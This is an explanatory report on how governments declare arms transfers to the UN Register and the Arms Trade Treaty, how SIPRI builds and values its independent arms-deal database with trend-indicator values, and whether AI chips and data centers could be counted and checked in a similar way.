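# Independent arms transfer databases as a check on official declarations, and whether AI chips and data centers can be tracked the same way

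## What governments report about arms transfers, and why outsiders check it

An arms transfer is the movement of weapons from one country to another, whether they are sold for cash or on credit, bartered or given away. Governments report what they exported, imported or hold in official declarations, which they send each year to the United Nations and, if they have joined the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, to its secretariat. Nobody inspects these declarations, but independent compilers keep separate records. The main one is the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which has published a list of arms deals since its first yearbook (1968/69). SIPRI works from open sources, which anyone can read or buy. Its list fills gaps in the official declarations and provides a check on them. Researchers now count AI chips and data centers in a similar way, and their counts might one day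 help check what a government declares about its computing capacity.

### The UN Register and the Arms Trade Treaty

Official statistics on the arms trade go back to the League of Nations, which published the value of each country's arms imports and exports from 1925 to 1938. No worldwide official series followed for half a century. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 with an army that foreign suppliers had helped equip, the UN General Assembly voted 150 to 0 in December 1991 to create the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms (UN Register). The hope was that governments would misjudge their neighbours less often if they could see what those neighbours were buying, and that dangerous build-ups would show early. The Register does not limit sales, and *Arms Watch* (Laurance, Wezeman and Wulf 1993), a SIPRI study of its first year, stresses that it is not an arms control mechanism.

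The UN asks every member state to report by 31 May each year how many weapons it delivered to and received from each other country in the previous calendar year. Reporting to the UN Register of Conventional Arms is voluntary. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), which runs the Register, lists seven categories: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, and missiles with their launchers. The UN also asks about small arms. Governments with no transfers to declare should file a "nil report", and those that plan no trade can file one that stays valid for three years.

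A return consists of lines, each giving a number of items and a partner country. Poland's return for 2017, which Wezeman (2019) uses as an example in *Reporting to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms for 2017*, has four lines under battle tanks: 23 to Czechia, three to Germany, one to the United States, and seven of a different kind to the United States. Governments may add the model but do not have to. They report deliveries, not orders, and give no financial values. Wezeman, Béraud-Sudreau and Wezeman (2020), in *Transparency in Arms Procurement*, point out that returns seldom distinguish new weapons from second-hand ones, and that the seven categories omit important military equipment such as refuelling aircraft, air defence systems and radars.

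The Arms Trade Treaty entered into force in December 2014 and had 118 parties by August 2026, not including the United States or Russia. It legally requires its parties to report every year and to include small arms. In other respects, its rules are looser than the UN Register's. *Ten Years of ATT Reporting* (Stohl and Bramlett, 2025) quotes Article 13(3), which lets a government report "authorized or actual" transfers and leave out anything commercially sensitive or relevant to national security. The standard form also lets governments give a financial value instead of the number of items. A government can also restrict its whole report to the other parties and the secretariat, as China does, although China publishes its arms exports through the Register.

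Whether a government reports authorized or actual transfers can change its figures considerably. An authorization is a licence to export, which the exporter may use over several years, use only in part or never use. Germany warns in its report that licences set maximum quantities and may run for more than a year. A report of forty vehicles licensed and a report of ten delivered can therefore both be accurate for the same contract in the same year. Of the 22 governments that publicly reported exports of major weapons for 2024, Stohl and Bramlett found that 12 gave actual deliveries, four gave authorizations, three mixed the two and three did not say which they meant. Poland stated in its report that it had used the security exemption to leave out its donations to Ukraine.

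### Three ways to check a return

UN staff collect and publish the returns but do not verify them, so checking is left to readers. The Register does have one safeguard, which Laurance and colleagues describe. Both the exporting and importing governments should report each transfer, so a government that leaves out a sale risks the buyer reporting it. Sometimes one government's return fills a gap in the other's. Australia declined to say how many missiles and launchers it had imported from the United States in 2017, but the American return gave the number as four.

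That makes two possible checks on any declared deal, the exporter's return and the importer's. They can fail together in several ways.

The most common problem is that one side files nothing. South Korea bought 36 AH-64E attack helicopters from the United States. The United States reported the first 18 for 2016, but Wezeman found that it left the other 18 out of its return for 2017. South Korea filed no return for 2017. Anyone relying on the UN Register would have concluded that half the order had not arrived, even though officials in both countries and the press were openly reporting the deliveries.

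If neither the exporter nor the importer reports a transfer, it does not appear in the Register. Going by the lists of reporting states in Stohl and Bramlett, neither the United States nor Saudi Arabia had filed a Register return for 2024 by 5 October 2025. At that date, the Register therefore showed no transfers of American weapons to Saudi Arabia for 2024, whether or not any had taken place.

Sometimes both governments file returns but omit the same deal. Russia delivered at least four T-72B3 tanks to Belarus in 2017. The delivery was publicly known by the middle of that year, and the tanks took part in an exercise a few months later, but neither country listed them in its return to the UN. Wezeman does not know why, and says that such gaps may come from mistakes in compiling the returns or from an agreement between the two governments to leave a deal out. These omissions are the hardest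 to detect from the returns because there is no discrepancy between them.

A third check, which can address all of these problems, is to compare official declarations with records compiled by a party that is neither the exporter nor the importer. The main such record is SIPRI's list of arms deals. SIPRI could record the helicopters and the tanks because officials, companies or journalists had mentioned them in public. It cannot demand documents or enter a base, so it too can miss a deal that leaves no public trace.

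Outside checks are useful even if governments don't invent figures. Adam Daniel Rotfeld, then SIPRI's director, wrote in the foreword to *Arms Watch* that governments were unlikely to falsify data and would instead present it in ways that suited their policies. The examples above fit that view, since all of them are omissions, which a reader cannot find by studying one return.

### How many governments report

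The first two checks are available more often when more governments file. Participation in the UN Register peaked with the returns for 2001, which 124 governments filed according to Wezeman and 126 according to SIPRI (2015). It then fell to less than a quarter of the UN's 193 members before partly recovering. The most recent figures come from *Status of Reporting* (Nijs, 2026), a presentation by an official of the Arms Trade Treaty's secretariat.

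| Year of the transfers | Returns to the UN Register | Date of the count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 78 | September 1993 | Laurance and colleagues |
| 2001 | 124 or 126 | 2019 and 2015 | Wezeman; SIPRI |
| 2017 | 48 | March 2019 | Wezeman |
| 2018 | 43 | August 2020 | Wezeman and colleagues |
| 2024 | 68 | October 2025 | Stohl and Bramlett |
| 2025 | 72 | August 2026 | Nijs |

The figure for 2025 is the sum of two numbers that Nijs gives separately, 68 and 4, which appear to count returns in the Register's database and further returns on UNODA's website. All such counts rise as late returns come in, and the count for 2024 had reached 76 by August 2026.

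Part of the recovery has an administrative cause. Since 2021 the treaty's reporting form has included a box that a government can tick to let UNODA reuse its treaty report as a Register return, and 41 of the 70 treaty reports for 2025 went to UNODA. A UN expert group, cited by Stohl and Bramlett, found that this route had raised reporting from regions with few returns, particularly Africa and Latin America and the Caribbean. However, the largest importers are mostly in other regions.

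The treaty makes reporting a legal duty, but some parties still do not report. By late August 2026, 70 of the 115 parties that owed a report for 2025 (61 per cent) had sent one, and 30 per cent of those reports were not public. For 2015, the first year, 87 per cent of the reports due eventually arrived.

The number of returns also doesn't show which states file them. Most large exporters report, but most large importers do not. For 2017, all of the ten largest exporters of major arms except Israel filed with the UN Register. (SIPRI uses "major arms" for large weapons and key components, such as aircraft, ships, armoured vehicles and guided missiles.) Of the ten largest importers, only India, China and Australia filed. Those ten importers accounted for 52 per cent of the world's imports of major arms in 2013–17, and the three that reported accounted for 20 per cent. Saudi Arabia, the second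 largest importer of the period, had never filed a return when SIPRI reviewed the Register in 2015.

The individual lines show the same imbalance. Governments reported 306 lines of exports for 2017, and half of them (153) went to countries that filed no report. Only 11 of the 83 import lines named a supplier that had not reported. For those 153 export lines, readers had no importer's report to compare with the exporter's, so they had to rely on the exporter's report or find a third source.

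UNODA estimates that the Register captures around 90 per cent of the volume of the global arms trade, because the biggest exporters report fairly consistently. That is plausible for a year like 2017, but only for exporters' returns. Wezeman puts the share covered by importers' returns at well under half. The 90 per cent estimate also depends on a few governments filing. When Stohl and Bramlett counted 68 returns for 2024, the United States, Russia and France, the three largest exporters of 2013–17, were all missing, though they may well have filed since. Those 68 returns almost certainly covered less of the trade than the 48 for 2017 had, so a rising number of returns is weak evidence that they cover more of the trade.

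### AI chips, data centers and a declaration of computing capacity

AI chips are processors specialized for training or running AI models. Both tasks consist mostly of multiplying huge tables of numbers. Examples include Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). An AI data center is a building or group of buildings that holds such chips, often many thousands, along with their power supply, cooling and the network that lets them work on one task.

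Chips differ widely in speed, so a simple count of them, like a count of "combat aircraft", is a poor measure of capability. Analysts therefore convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak performance in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision kind common in AI. A common measure for data centers is IT power, the electricity that the computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling and other overheads.

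Governments might want to declare their AI chips and data centers to each other because computing capacity limits how large a model a country or company can train, how quickly it can train it, and how many copies it can run. Computing capacity is also easier to count than software, which can be copied perfectly and sent across borders in seconds. Advanced chips are physical goods made by a small number of manufacturers, and the buildings that house them are large and need a great deal of power. If states agreed to cap or slow the training of the most powerful models, each would want to know how many chips of each type the others had at the start, where they were, and how much power each site had.

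Such a declaration would mainly cover what a state has on its territory, whereas an arms export return covers what crossed its border last year. Governments may also report their military holdings and their purchases from domestic industry to the UN Register, but the UN only "invites" this information, while it "requests" the rest. Wezeman and colleagues found that 18 of the 43 returns for 2018 included holdings. No other government owes a matching return for holdings. A chip exporter could confirm what it shipped to a country, but not how many of those chips still work, how many have moved on to a third country, or how many chips the country made for itself. Verifying those figures would take inspection or a third check.

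## How SIPRI turns open sources into records of arms deals

SIPRI opened in Stockholm in 1966 and began collecting data on arms transfers a year later. It published its first register of deals in 1969. Much of the early work dealt with what people then called the third world, and in 1975 SIPRI issued a separate register of deals with 97 of those countries. The database now covers the whole world from 1950 onwards. It held about 15,000 transfers in 1993, according to Laurance and colleagues. Wezeman (2015) reports in *International arms transfers* that by January 2015 it held records of more than 39,000 deals and over 5,700 weapon systems.

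SIPRI updated the database on 9 March 2026 to include deliveries made in 2025. *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026), the fact sheet released with the update, identifies 66 states that supplied major arms in 2021–25, and 162 states and four non-state armed groups that received them. The fact sheet describes the database as the only public resource with consistent information on all such transfers since 1950, though this information is "often estimates". A small team maintains the database, which had more than 150,000 visits in a year, but SIPRI (2026) calls funding "a recurring challenge" and asks readers for donations.

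### Where the information comes from

As Laurance and colleagues wrote, "SIPRI has no independent or special access to information." Its researchers use public sources. In the mid-1990s, they compiled SIPRI's registers largely from about 200 publications from around the world (SIPRI 1995).

The current list in SIPRI's *Sources and methods* includes newspapers, reference books, television, blogs and online discussion forums. It also includes arms companies' press releases and annual reports, defence white papers, budget documents, parliamentary records, governments' national reports on arms exports and the UN Register itself. SIPRI also uses reports by non-governmental organizations and UN panels of experts, according to the introduction to Maureen Quinn's interview with Paul Holtom, then director of SIPRI's arms transfers programme. SIPRI most often consults trade periodicals such as *Defense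 News* and *Jane's Defence Weekly*, newspapers, official government publications and the UN Register.

These sources tend to reveal different parts of a deal. A budget paper may show that a parliament approved the money for 40 vehicles but not whether any have arrived, while a photograph on a forum may prove that at least one has. Much of the work is deciding whether such fragments belong to the same deal.

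SIPRI (1995) also said it would accept information that governments or manufacturers offered directly only if it could cite the source. That rule excludes confidential tips, even accurate ones, and means that an outsider could in principle find everything the researchers used.

### Reading a record

SIPRI adds a deal to its database only once it has verified reliable information that the buyer has placed an order or that deliveries have begun. Talks, expressions of interest and rumours are not enough. The deal must also involve major arms and a military recipient.

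The entries below come from SIPRI's register for 1992, which Laurance and colleagues reprinted. The layout has changed little since.

| Supplier and recipient | Number ordered | Weapon | Year of order | Year(s) of deliveries | Number delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States to Greece | 150 | M-113 armoured personnel carrier | (1991) | 1992 | (50) |
| United States to Argentina | 36 | A-4M Skyhawk-2 ground-attack aircraft | 1992 | 1992 | 36 |
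| Soviet Union to China | 24 | Su-27 Flanker fighter aircraft | 1991 | 1991–92 | 24 |
| Soviet Union to China | (144) | AA-10 Alamo air-to-air missile | 1991 | 1991–92 | (144) |

In the Greek entry, the number ordered is 150, followed by the weapon's designation, M-113, and a description. SIPRI now gives the designation and description in separate fields. The year of order, 1991, is in brackets because SIPRI was not sure of it. (If the recipient builds the weapon under licence, this field holds the year of the licence.) The year of deliveries is 1992, and SIPRI would have left the field blank if nothing had arrived. The number delivered, 50, is also in brackets.

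A current record also has a comments field, which can include the price of the deal, the declared purpose of the weapons, whether they were military aid, and any offsets (side agreements such as investment in the buyer's own industry).

A SIPRI record contains more detail than a line in a UN return, but the two are hard to compare. A return covers one calendar year, while a current SIPRI record gives a single total for all the years in which deliveries took place. If 60 vehicles arrived between 2022 and 2025, a reader may not be able to tell how many should appear in the return for 2024.

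### Brackets, estimates and unknown suppliers

A bracket means "uncertain data or SIPRI estimate". The notation doesn't distinguish between the two or give a range, so nobody outside SIPRI can tell whether the (50) in the Greek entry came from a vague press report or from an assumption about how fast the United States would ship the vehicles.

Sources often disagree, and many are incomplete. SIPRI's stated policy in both situations is to make "informed cautious estimates". When it knows the type of weapon but not the number or the dates, it estimates them, most commonly for missiles. Reports of aircraft and ship sales often omit the accompanying missiles. SIPRI (1995) explained that in such cases it assumed the standard armament listed in a reference work such as *Jane's*, unless it had explicit evidence that the supplier had removed or changed the weapons.

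The Chinese entries look like a product of this method. SIPRI recorded 24 Su-27 fighters without brackets and 144 AA-10 missiles in brackets, exactly six per aircraft. Another entry for the same year has 96 missiles of a second type, exactly four per aircraft. If SIPRI did get those figures by multiplying, they rest on a reasonable guess about how many missiles a fighter carries, and nobody had observed 144 missiles. A government return with a different number would then not be suspicious for that reason alone.

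When SIPRI can identify a weapon but not where it came from, it enters the supplier as "unknown". It does the same for recipients it cannot identify with an acceptable degree of certainty. George and colleagues record, for example, that the Rapid Support Forces, which are fighting the army in Sudan's civil war, received four pieces of artillery and at least one air defence system from unknown suppliers in 2021–25. The army received a combat aircraft, also from an unknown supplier. Such entries show that a transfer took place, but they cannot be used to check any particular exporter's declaration.

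SIPRI has to decide which state to name as the supplier, even when all the parties are known. At least 25 states agreed in 2025 to buy major arms from the United States and pass them to Ukraine. SIPRI counts these as American exports to Ukraine, so the states that paid do not appear as suppliers. If one of those states reported the weapons as its own donation, its report would name a different supplier from SIPRI's, even if both were right about what arrived.

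Because SIPRI estimates cautiously, its figures tend to be too low. *Sources and methods for arms transfers data*, an appendix to SIPRI's 2007 yearbook, says they "may very well be underestimates". The Greek entry was an underestimate, since both Greece and the United States reported to the UN that all 150 vehicles had arrived in 1992, three times SIPRI's figure.

The admission rule has a similar effect and can change a ranking. In the 2026 data, Morocco overtook Algeria as the largest importer of major arms in Africa, with 1.0 per cent of the world total against 0.9 per cent. But Algeria is often secretive about its imports, and George and colleagues mention several unverified reports of deals with Russia which suggest that their estimate for Algeria may be too low. The gap is so small that counting a few of those deals could put Algeria back ahead.

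Because SIPRI's caution tends to lower its figures, a SIPRI figure below a government's is weak evidence that the government's is too high. A SIPRI figure above the government's deserves more attention, because caution should have lowered it. Mistakes about dates are an exception, since they can add deliveries to a year in which none took place.

### A sale that SIPRI recorded too early

The Argentine entry in the table contains such a mistake. At the end of 1992 the press widely reported that the United States was selling Argentina 36 second-hand Skyhawks. SIPRI's researchers entered the sale in that year's register and recorded all 36 aircraft as delivered. They used no brackets, so a reader would have taken the delivery as confirmed.

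Then, in the first returns to the UN Register, Argentina declared that it had imported nothing in the Register's categories in 1992, and the United States did not list the aircraft either. Governments also omit transfers that did happen, so the returns alone did not prove that the aircraft had not arrived. But sources that appeared during 1993 also put the delivery later, and Laurance and colleagues concluded that the aircraft would probably arrive that year. This was still too early, because the Skyhawks first went through a long modernization programme and did not enter Argentine service until the late 1990s.

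The order was real, and under SIPRI's rules it belonged in the register from the start. But SIPRI mistakenly treated reports of a sale as evidence of a delivery. Having many reports did not make a delivery more certain, since they could all repeat the same announcement. The two governments were right to leave the aircraft out of their declarations, so when SIPRI's records and official declarations differ, SIPRI may be wrong.

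### Each release replaces the last

SIPRI revises its database and republishes the whole series rather than issuing corrections to old tables. The March 2026 release replaced all its previous data on arms transfers, back to 1950, and SIPRI (2022) described the March 2022 release in the same way. If new information comes out about a delivery in 1965, the researchers will change the entry for that year. They also invite readers to report errors by email.

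SIPRI also changes its definitions retroactively. In 2006 it began to count gun turrets for armoured vehicles and ships when they came from a different country than the vehicle or ship, and it applied the change to every year since 1950. SIPRI therefore warns against combining figures from different yearbooks. The figure for a country's 1992 imports may differ between two editions because researchers learned of another shipment, or only because they now count turrets.

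This is the right policy for most purposes, since it gives users the best current estimate for every year on one set of definitions. But once SIPRI has revised an entry in light of a government's declaration, anyone checking that declaration can no longer see in the latest release what the researchers believed beforehand. The record has no field for the date of a change or the reason for it.

### One statement counted twice

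A SIPRI figure can seem to confirm a government's declaration when it was copied from that declaration. This circular confirmation is a real risk because the UN Register and other official publications are among the sources SIPRI uses most. For example, if a ministry tells the UN that it exported 20 tanks and a SIPRI researcher enters that number, someone who later compares the two may conclude that an independent institute has confirmed the ministry's figure, even though the ministry is the only source for both.

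In the Register's first year, for example, Bulgaria reported delivering 210 artillery pieces to Syria, and China reported delivering 106 to Iran. Neither Syria nor Iran filed a return, and Laurance and colleagues had found no earlier public record of the deliveries. They expected to use the UN returns to correct SIPRI's data. If SIPRI then added the Bulgarian guns, its database would match Bulgaria's return, but Bulgaria would still be the only source for the delivery.

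The Greek vehicles are a better case because the importer and the exporter both reported 150. But if SIPRI raised its figure from 50 to 150 because of those reports, its figure does not independently confirm them.

Even without the UN Register, SIPRI would still rely partly on information from governments, because trade journals quote ministries and ministries publish the same figures in several places. Laurance and colleagues noted that much of the public data on arms transfers comes from government sources. Ten years later, Wezeman (2003), in *The Future of the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms*, found that most of what governments told the Register was already available in other open sources, official and unofficial, and often in more detail. SIPRI can therefore often build an entry without a government's return to the Register. However, an article in *Defense News*, a national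 export report and a UN return may all originate with the same ministry official.

SIPRI has also given information to governments. Between January and March 1993, before the first returns were due, the UN held workshops in Tokyo, Buenos Aires, Warsaw and Florence for the officials who would compile them. At each workshop, a SIPRI researcher presented SIPRI's own data on 1992 deliveries. This was a sensible way to help officials with an unfamiliar form, and there is no evidence that any of them copied SIPRI's numbers. But it means that the parties had not worked in complete isolation, even for the first comparison between the two registers.

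SIPRI's researchers compare official figures with other sources, fill gaps from secondary sources they trust, and mark their own estimates as estimates. Aude Fleurant described this practice in a 2016 post for the Forum on the Arms Trade, when she directed SIPRI's arms and military expenditure programme. In one case, the United States had reported delivering 36 M-ATV armoured vehicles to Saudi Arabia in 2015, but other sources suggested that many more must have arrived in 2014 or 2015. Fleurant also mentioned discrepancies between the Pentagon's own reporting and the US report to the UN for 2014.

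SIPRI is independent in that it neither buys nor sells the arms, but its evidence may not be independent, so each entry has to be checked separately.

### Telling a corroborated entry from a copied one

The published record has no field for sources, which makes an entry harder to check. According to the 2007 appendix, the researchers document the sources and calculations behind their estimates inside the database, but SIPRI does not publish them. The World Peace Foundation's *Just how big is the international arms trade?* criticizes two US government compilations for a similar reason. Both give lower figures for some European exporters than those countries' own reports do, and because the compilers do not reveal their sources, nobody can judge whether the lower figures are justified. SIPRI publishes far more detail about each deal, but readers still can't check its sources to see why an entry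 lists 50 vehicles and not 150.

Some of SIPRI's entries cannot be copies of a UN return because neither the supplier nor the recipient declared the transfer, as with the Russian tanks that went to Belarus in 2017. Where SIPRI's figure differs from the official one, it must have come from another source, SIPRI's own estimate, or an earlier version of the official figure.

Extra detail in a SIPRI entry is weaker evidence that the entry is independent of the official return. The American return for 1992 gave 192 armoured combat vehicles for Saudi Arabia without naming a type, whereas SIPRI listed M-113s and M-2 Bradleys as separate deals. If a current entry added types in this way, SIPRI would need another source for them, but it could still have taken the total from the return.

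SIPRI uses brackets to mark uncertain figures, but a figure without them has not necessarily been corroborated. The Skyhawk entry had no brackets and was wrong. SIPRI may even stop treating a figure as uncertain because an official source gives an exact number. If so, some of the entries that look most reliable would be copies of official figures.

Dates offer a better test of whether a SIPRI entry drew on a government's return to the UN. SIPRI publishes its data for the previous year in March, and governments have until 31 May to send the UN their returns for the same year. In 2016 the United States began adding its figures for 2015 only in the first week of May. So when SIPRI first publishes an entry for a recent delivery, it has usually not seen the return. This makes a saved copy of the March release much better for checking returns than the next release, by which time SIPRI may have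 read them. Old yearbooks can be used the same way for earlier periods, because their printed registers preserve what SIPRI believed at the time. But this test rules out only the return itself as a source. SIPRI may still have relied on another official statement, such as a ministry's announcement of the delivery to the press in January.

When an entry matches a return and no older release is available, the user has to look for the underlying evidence. The best evidence would exist even if the declaring government had said nothing, such as a debate in the buyer's parliament, a local newspaper's report of a ship arriving, or dated photographs that show enough different aircraft to support the count. A manufacturer's delivery figures are useful but may not be independent, since the exporting government may have got its number from the company. The search is most likely to succeed for ships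 and large aircraft, and is much harder for artillery, which SIPRI has long found difficult to track, and for missiles, which seldom appear in public individually.

Users can therefore sometimes show that SIPRI did not copy an entry from a government's declaration, but they can rarely show from the database alone that two unconnected sources support it. If SIPRI still keeps the internal notes it described in 2007, it could publish a source for each entry, or at least mark the entries that rest only on a government's word, without collecting anything new. Readers could then see which entries can serve as a third check.

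## How SIPRI values weapons without knowing their price

Counting items would give a missile the same weight as a frigate, so SIPRI converts every item in its register to a common unit before working out a country's share of world arms exports or whether its imports have grown. It uses its own unit, the trend-indicator value (TIV), instead of money. SIPRI bases the TIV on what weapons cost to produce and how they perform, not on what the buyer paid. Morocco's 1.0 per cent of world imports, for example, is its share of all the TIV that SIPRI recorded for 2021–25.

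### Why SIPRI does not add up contract prices

Many deals have no public price. In *Measuring International Arms Transfers*, Holtom, Bromley and Simmel (2012) found no price for two German deliveries made in 2011: three patrol ships to Brunei and 59 refurbished Leopard tanks to Singapore. The ships made Brunei the largest recipient of German arms that year, but a total of the known prices would have left them out.

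Public prices usually cover much more than the weapons. Contracts often include spare parts, ammunition, training, support vehicles and changes to the buyer's software. The United States agreed to a $3 billion deal for 345 UH-72A Lakota helicopters, which are based on a European design, but $2 billion of that was for 20 years of support. The price per helicopter is $8.7 million with support included and $2.9 million without it. Governments also seldom publish the discounts or loan terms they agreed, so even an itemized price may not be what the buyer paid.

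Second-hand weapons can be extremely cheap. Holtom and colleagues report a deal to sell Chile 146 used German Marder infantry fighting vehicles for €7.3 million, or €50,000 each. Gifts have no price, and they have recently made up a large part of the trade. George and colleagues found that 24 per cent of Germany's exports of major arms in 2021–25 went to Ukraine as aid, as did a quarter of American exports to Europe. Ukraine was the world's largest importer in that period, with 9.7 per cent of the total, but it would have ranked much lower if imports were measured by payments.

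Customs records do not solve the problem, because the standard international trade codes put military aircraft and warships in the same categories as civilian ones. Two other codes do cover weapons, one for arms and ammunition and one for tanks and other armoured vehicles. American exports under those two codes came to $7.1 billion in 2016, according to Perlo Freeman's *How Big Is the International Arms Trade?* (2018). American government-to-government arms sales alone averaged about $16 billion a year in 2012–16.

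### From a few known prices to a value for every weapon

SIPRI starts with a set of "core" weapons whose average unit price it can find in open sources. It assumes that these prices roughly reflect each weapon's value as a military resource. A $10 million combat aircraft therefore counts as twice the resource of a $5 million one, and a $100 million submarine counts as ten times the resource of the $10 million aircraft. According to Perlo Freeman, most of the core weapons are American because the United States publishes unit production costs. SIPRI converts those costs to constant 1990 prices.

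Most weapons have no known production cost, so SIPRI values them by comparison. SIPRI described the steps in its 2007 yearbook:

1. The researchers look for the core weapon whose description is closest to that of the weapon they want to value.
2. They compare the two weapons' weight, speed, range and payload. They would compare a 15-tonne combat aircraft, for example, with another of about that size.
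3. They compare other features, such as electronics, engines, armament and materials, and whether a vehicle has tracks or wheels.
4. They make sure that the core weapon dates from the same period, so that a fighter from the 1960s does not get the value of a modern one.

This gives the value of one new item. If another armed force has already used the weapon, SIPRI counts it at 40 per cent of that value. If the supplier has significantly refurbished or modified a used weapon before delivery, SIPRI counts it at 66 per cent. The value of a delivery is then:

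value of one new item × condition factor (1, 0.40 or 0.66) × number delivered

On its current methods page, SIPRI works through four deliveries from 2025.

| Delivery | One new item (million TIV) | Condition factor | Number | Total (million TIV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-15 Advanced Eagle combat aircraft, United States to Qatar | 75 | 1 | 6 | 450 |
| Used Rafale combat aircraft, France to Croatia | 55 | 0.40 | 4 | 88 |
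| Trent-700 aircraft engines, United Kingdom to United Arab Emirates | 6 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| K-9 self-propelled guns, South Korea to Australia | 4.5 | 1 | 2 | 9 |

SIPRI adds up all such deliveries to get a country's total for the year. Perlo Freeman gives the world total for 2017 as 31,106 million TIV, so six F-15s are worth about 1.4 per cent of a typical year's trade. A few large deliveries can therefore change a country's figures greatly. Germany's exports fell from 2.5 billion TIV in 2010 to 1.2 billion in 2011, and its share of the world total from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. SIPRI mostly compares five-year periods for this reason.

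The engines in the table were for tanker aircraft that the United Arab Emirates bought from France. SIPRI records engines, radars and some other large components separately if they come from a different country than the aircraft, ship or vehicle they go into. To avoid counting them twice, it subtracts their value from that of the whole weapon, according to its 2008 yearbook. SIPRI therefore credits the United Kingdom with the engines and France with the rest of the aircraft. When several states produce a weapon jointly, SIPRI credits it to the state where final assembly took place rather than dividing it up this way.

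### Weapons that the buyer builds under licence

The K-9 guns are a South Korean design, but Australia received them from a factory in Australia. SIPRI counts them as South Korean exports because it treats weapons made in the recipient country under a foreign designer's licence, known as licensed production, as transfers. It does so because it wants to track the spread of military capability, and the factory's location matters little for that. It dates the transfer to the year the recipient's armed forces get the finished weapon.

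SIPRI used to credit the licensing country with only part of the value of a weapon built abroad under its licence. Under the rule in SIPRI's 2002 yearbook, that part depended on the average share of the weapon's components that came from the licensing country. Those shares were hard to estimate and often changed during production, usually falling as local factories took over more of the work. In 2006 SIPRI dropped this calculation and began counting licensed production at full value, for past years as well as new ones.

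The change made the figures more consistent, but it credits the country that designed a weapon with work that other countries did. In 2011, for example, American forces received an estimated 55 Lakotas produced in the United States. SIPRI valued them at 2.2 million TIV each and counted all 121 million as German exports, about a tenth of Germany's total for the year.

The rule produced a stranger result in 2021, when SIPRI's figures for 2016–20 showed Russia as the second largest recipient of Ukrainian arms. Ukraine had banned exports of military goods to Russia in June 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, and SIPRI has no reports of any major arms physically moving from Ukraine to Russia after that year.

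Siemon Wezeman explained on SIPRI's website that the entry was for 15 An-148 transport aircraft, which the Ukrainian company Antonov designed and the Russian company VASO built in Russia under a licence from 2005. The Russian military ordered them in 2013, before the ban, and received the last in 2018.

SIPRI kept the An-148s in its database because it was not confident that Russia had built them without a valid licence. It was unclear whether the ban applied to existing agreements, or to an aircraft that Antonov had designed for civilian passengers. In 2016 VASO's parent company had announced that it would build no more An-148s after completing the order, which suggested to Wezeman that it still considered itself bound by the agreement. A Ukrainian media report from 2019 quoted Antonov's parent company as saying that production had continued under the licence. SIPRI noted the doubts in the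 entry's comments field and said it would remove the aircraft if it found compelling evidence that Ukraine had ended the licence or Russia had broken its terms.

Ukraine was reportedly due to supply about 30 per cent of each aircraft's components, so under SIPRI's old rule it would have been credited with the equivalent of four or five aircraft, not 15. That would have been closer to most people's idea of an export, though still odd because Ukraine had banned arms sales to the buyer.

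Because of licensed production, SIPRI's data can also conflict with accurate official declarations. If Ukraine had declared no arms exports to Russia for 2018, for example, its declaration could have been accurate despite conflicting with SIPRI's figures, since no finished aircraft crossed the border. Comparisons should first exclude licence-built weapons, which SIPRI lists separately in its register but includes in its TIV totals.

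### Trends and shares, but not money

SIPRI recommends the TIV for measuring trends over several years and for working out shares of the world total or of one country's trade. George and colleagues report, for example, that the volume of world arms transfers was 9.2 per cent higher in 2021–25 than in 2016–20. American exports grew by 27 per cent, so the American share rose from 36 to 42 per cent.

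SIPRI warns against comparing TIVs directly with a country's gross domestic product (GDP), military spending, revenue from arms sales or the value of its export licences. TIVs do not measure spending, so they cannot be used to calculate, for example, the share of GDP that a country spent on imported arms.

People often make this mistake anyway, partly because TIV figures can be close to financial values. For German deliveries in 2011, SIPRI's figure was 1.2 billion TIV, the US Congressional Research Service (CRS) estimated $1.6 billion, and the German government reported €1.3 billion ($1.65 billion). Holtom and colleagues call this similarity a coincidence. The German figure covered only what German law defines as "war weapons", while the CRS meant to include ammunition, spare parts, training and military construction. The CRS figure was probably too low, because everything in its broader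 definition should have added up to well above the German figure.

The TIV also does not measure how much stronger a weapon makes the country that receives it. An F-16 has the same value whether it goes to a well-trained air force or to one that can barely keep it flying. For counting what suppliers send, this is reasonable, but an analyst who wants to know which side of a conflict is stronger needs other evidence. (H100-equivalents, the comparable unit for AI chips, have the same limitation, but they at least start from a specified computing speed.)

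### Who decides what a fighter is worth

The comparison with core weapons requires judgement, and outsiders cannot see how SIPRI exercises it. Perlo Freeman, who worked at SIPRI from 2007 to 2016, wrote in 2018 that SIPRI published no full list of unit values and did not disclose its criteria for comparing weapons. He said that one staff member decided the values, and that nobody inside or outside the institute had reviewed them since the early 2000s. Readers can work out most values from the spreadsheet version of the database if SIPRI has recorded at least one delivery of the weapon. For example, they can learn that SIPRI values a Rafale at 55 million and an F-15 Advanced Eagle at 75 million, but they cannot see the reasons for the difference.

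Perlo Freeman's most striking example is the Russian Su-30MK fighter, to which SIPRI gave the same value as the American F-35. The Su-30MK is a development of the Su-27, which China was already buying in 1991, while the F-35 is a stealth aircraft that entered service in 2015. There may be a good argument for treating them as equals, since the Russian aircraft is larger and carries a heavy load, but SIPRI has not published one. If the value for the Su-30MK is too high, SIPRI's figure for Russia's share of world exports is also too high for every year in which Russia delivered the aircraft.

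Such an error distorts trends less. SIPRI applies the same unit value in every year, so if it overvalues a fighter by 20 per cent, a doubling of deliveries still appears as a doubling. The trend is distorted only when a country's mix of exports changes, for example from overvalued aircraft to undervalued ships.

In its published defence, SIPRI argues that values should be consistent over time and that real prices anchor the system. It recalculates a weapon's value when new technical information appears and applies the change to all earlier years. This defence does not answer the complaint about secrecy. SIPRI also concedes that the price of a core weapon may include optional equipment, technology development for other programmes, or a hidden subsidy to keep a manufacturer in business, but it accepts the price as genuine anyway. An inflated price then affects the value of every weapon that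 SIPRI compares with that core weapon.

Despite these criticisms, Perlo Freeman considers the TIV the best quantitative measure of arms transfers available, because production costs give it an objective basis. This seems right for broad comparisons, but rankings that depend on differences of a few tenths of a percentage point are much less reliable. If SIPRI published its unit values with a sentence explaining each, outside experts could find the doubtful ones.

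### Fixed discounts and missing services

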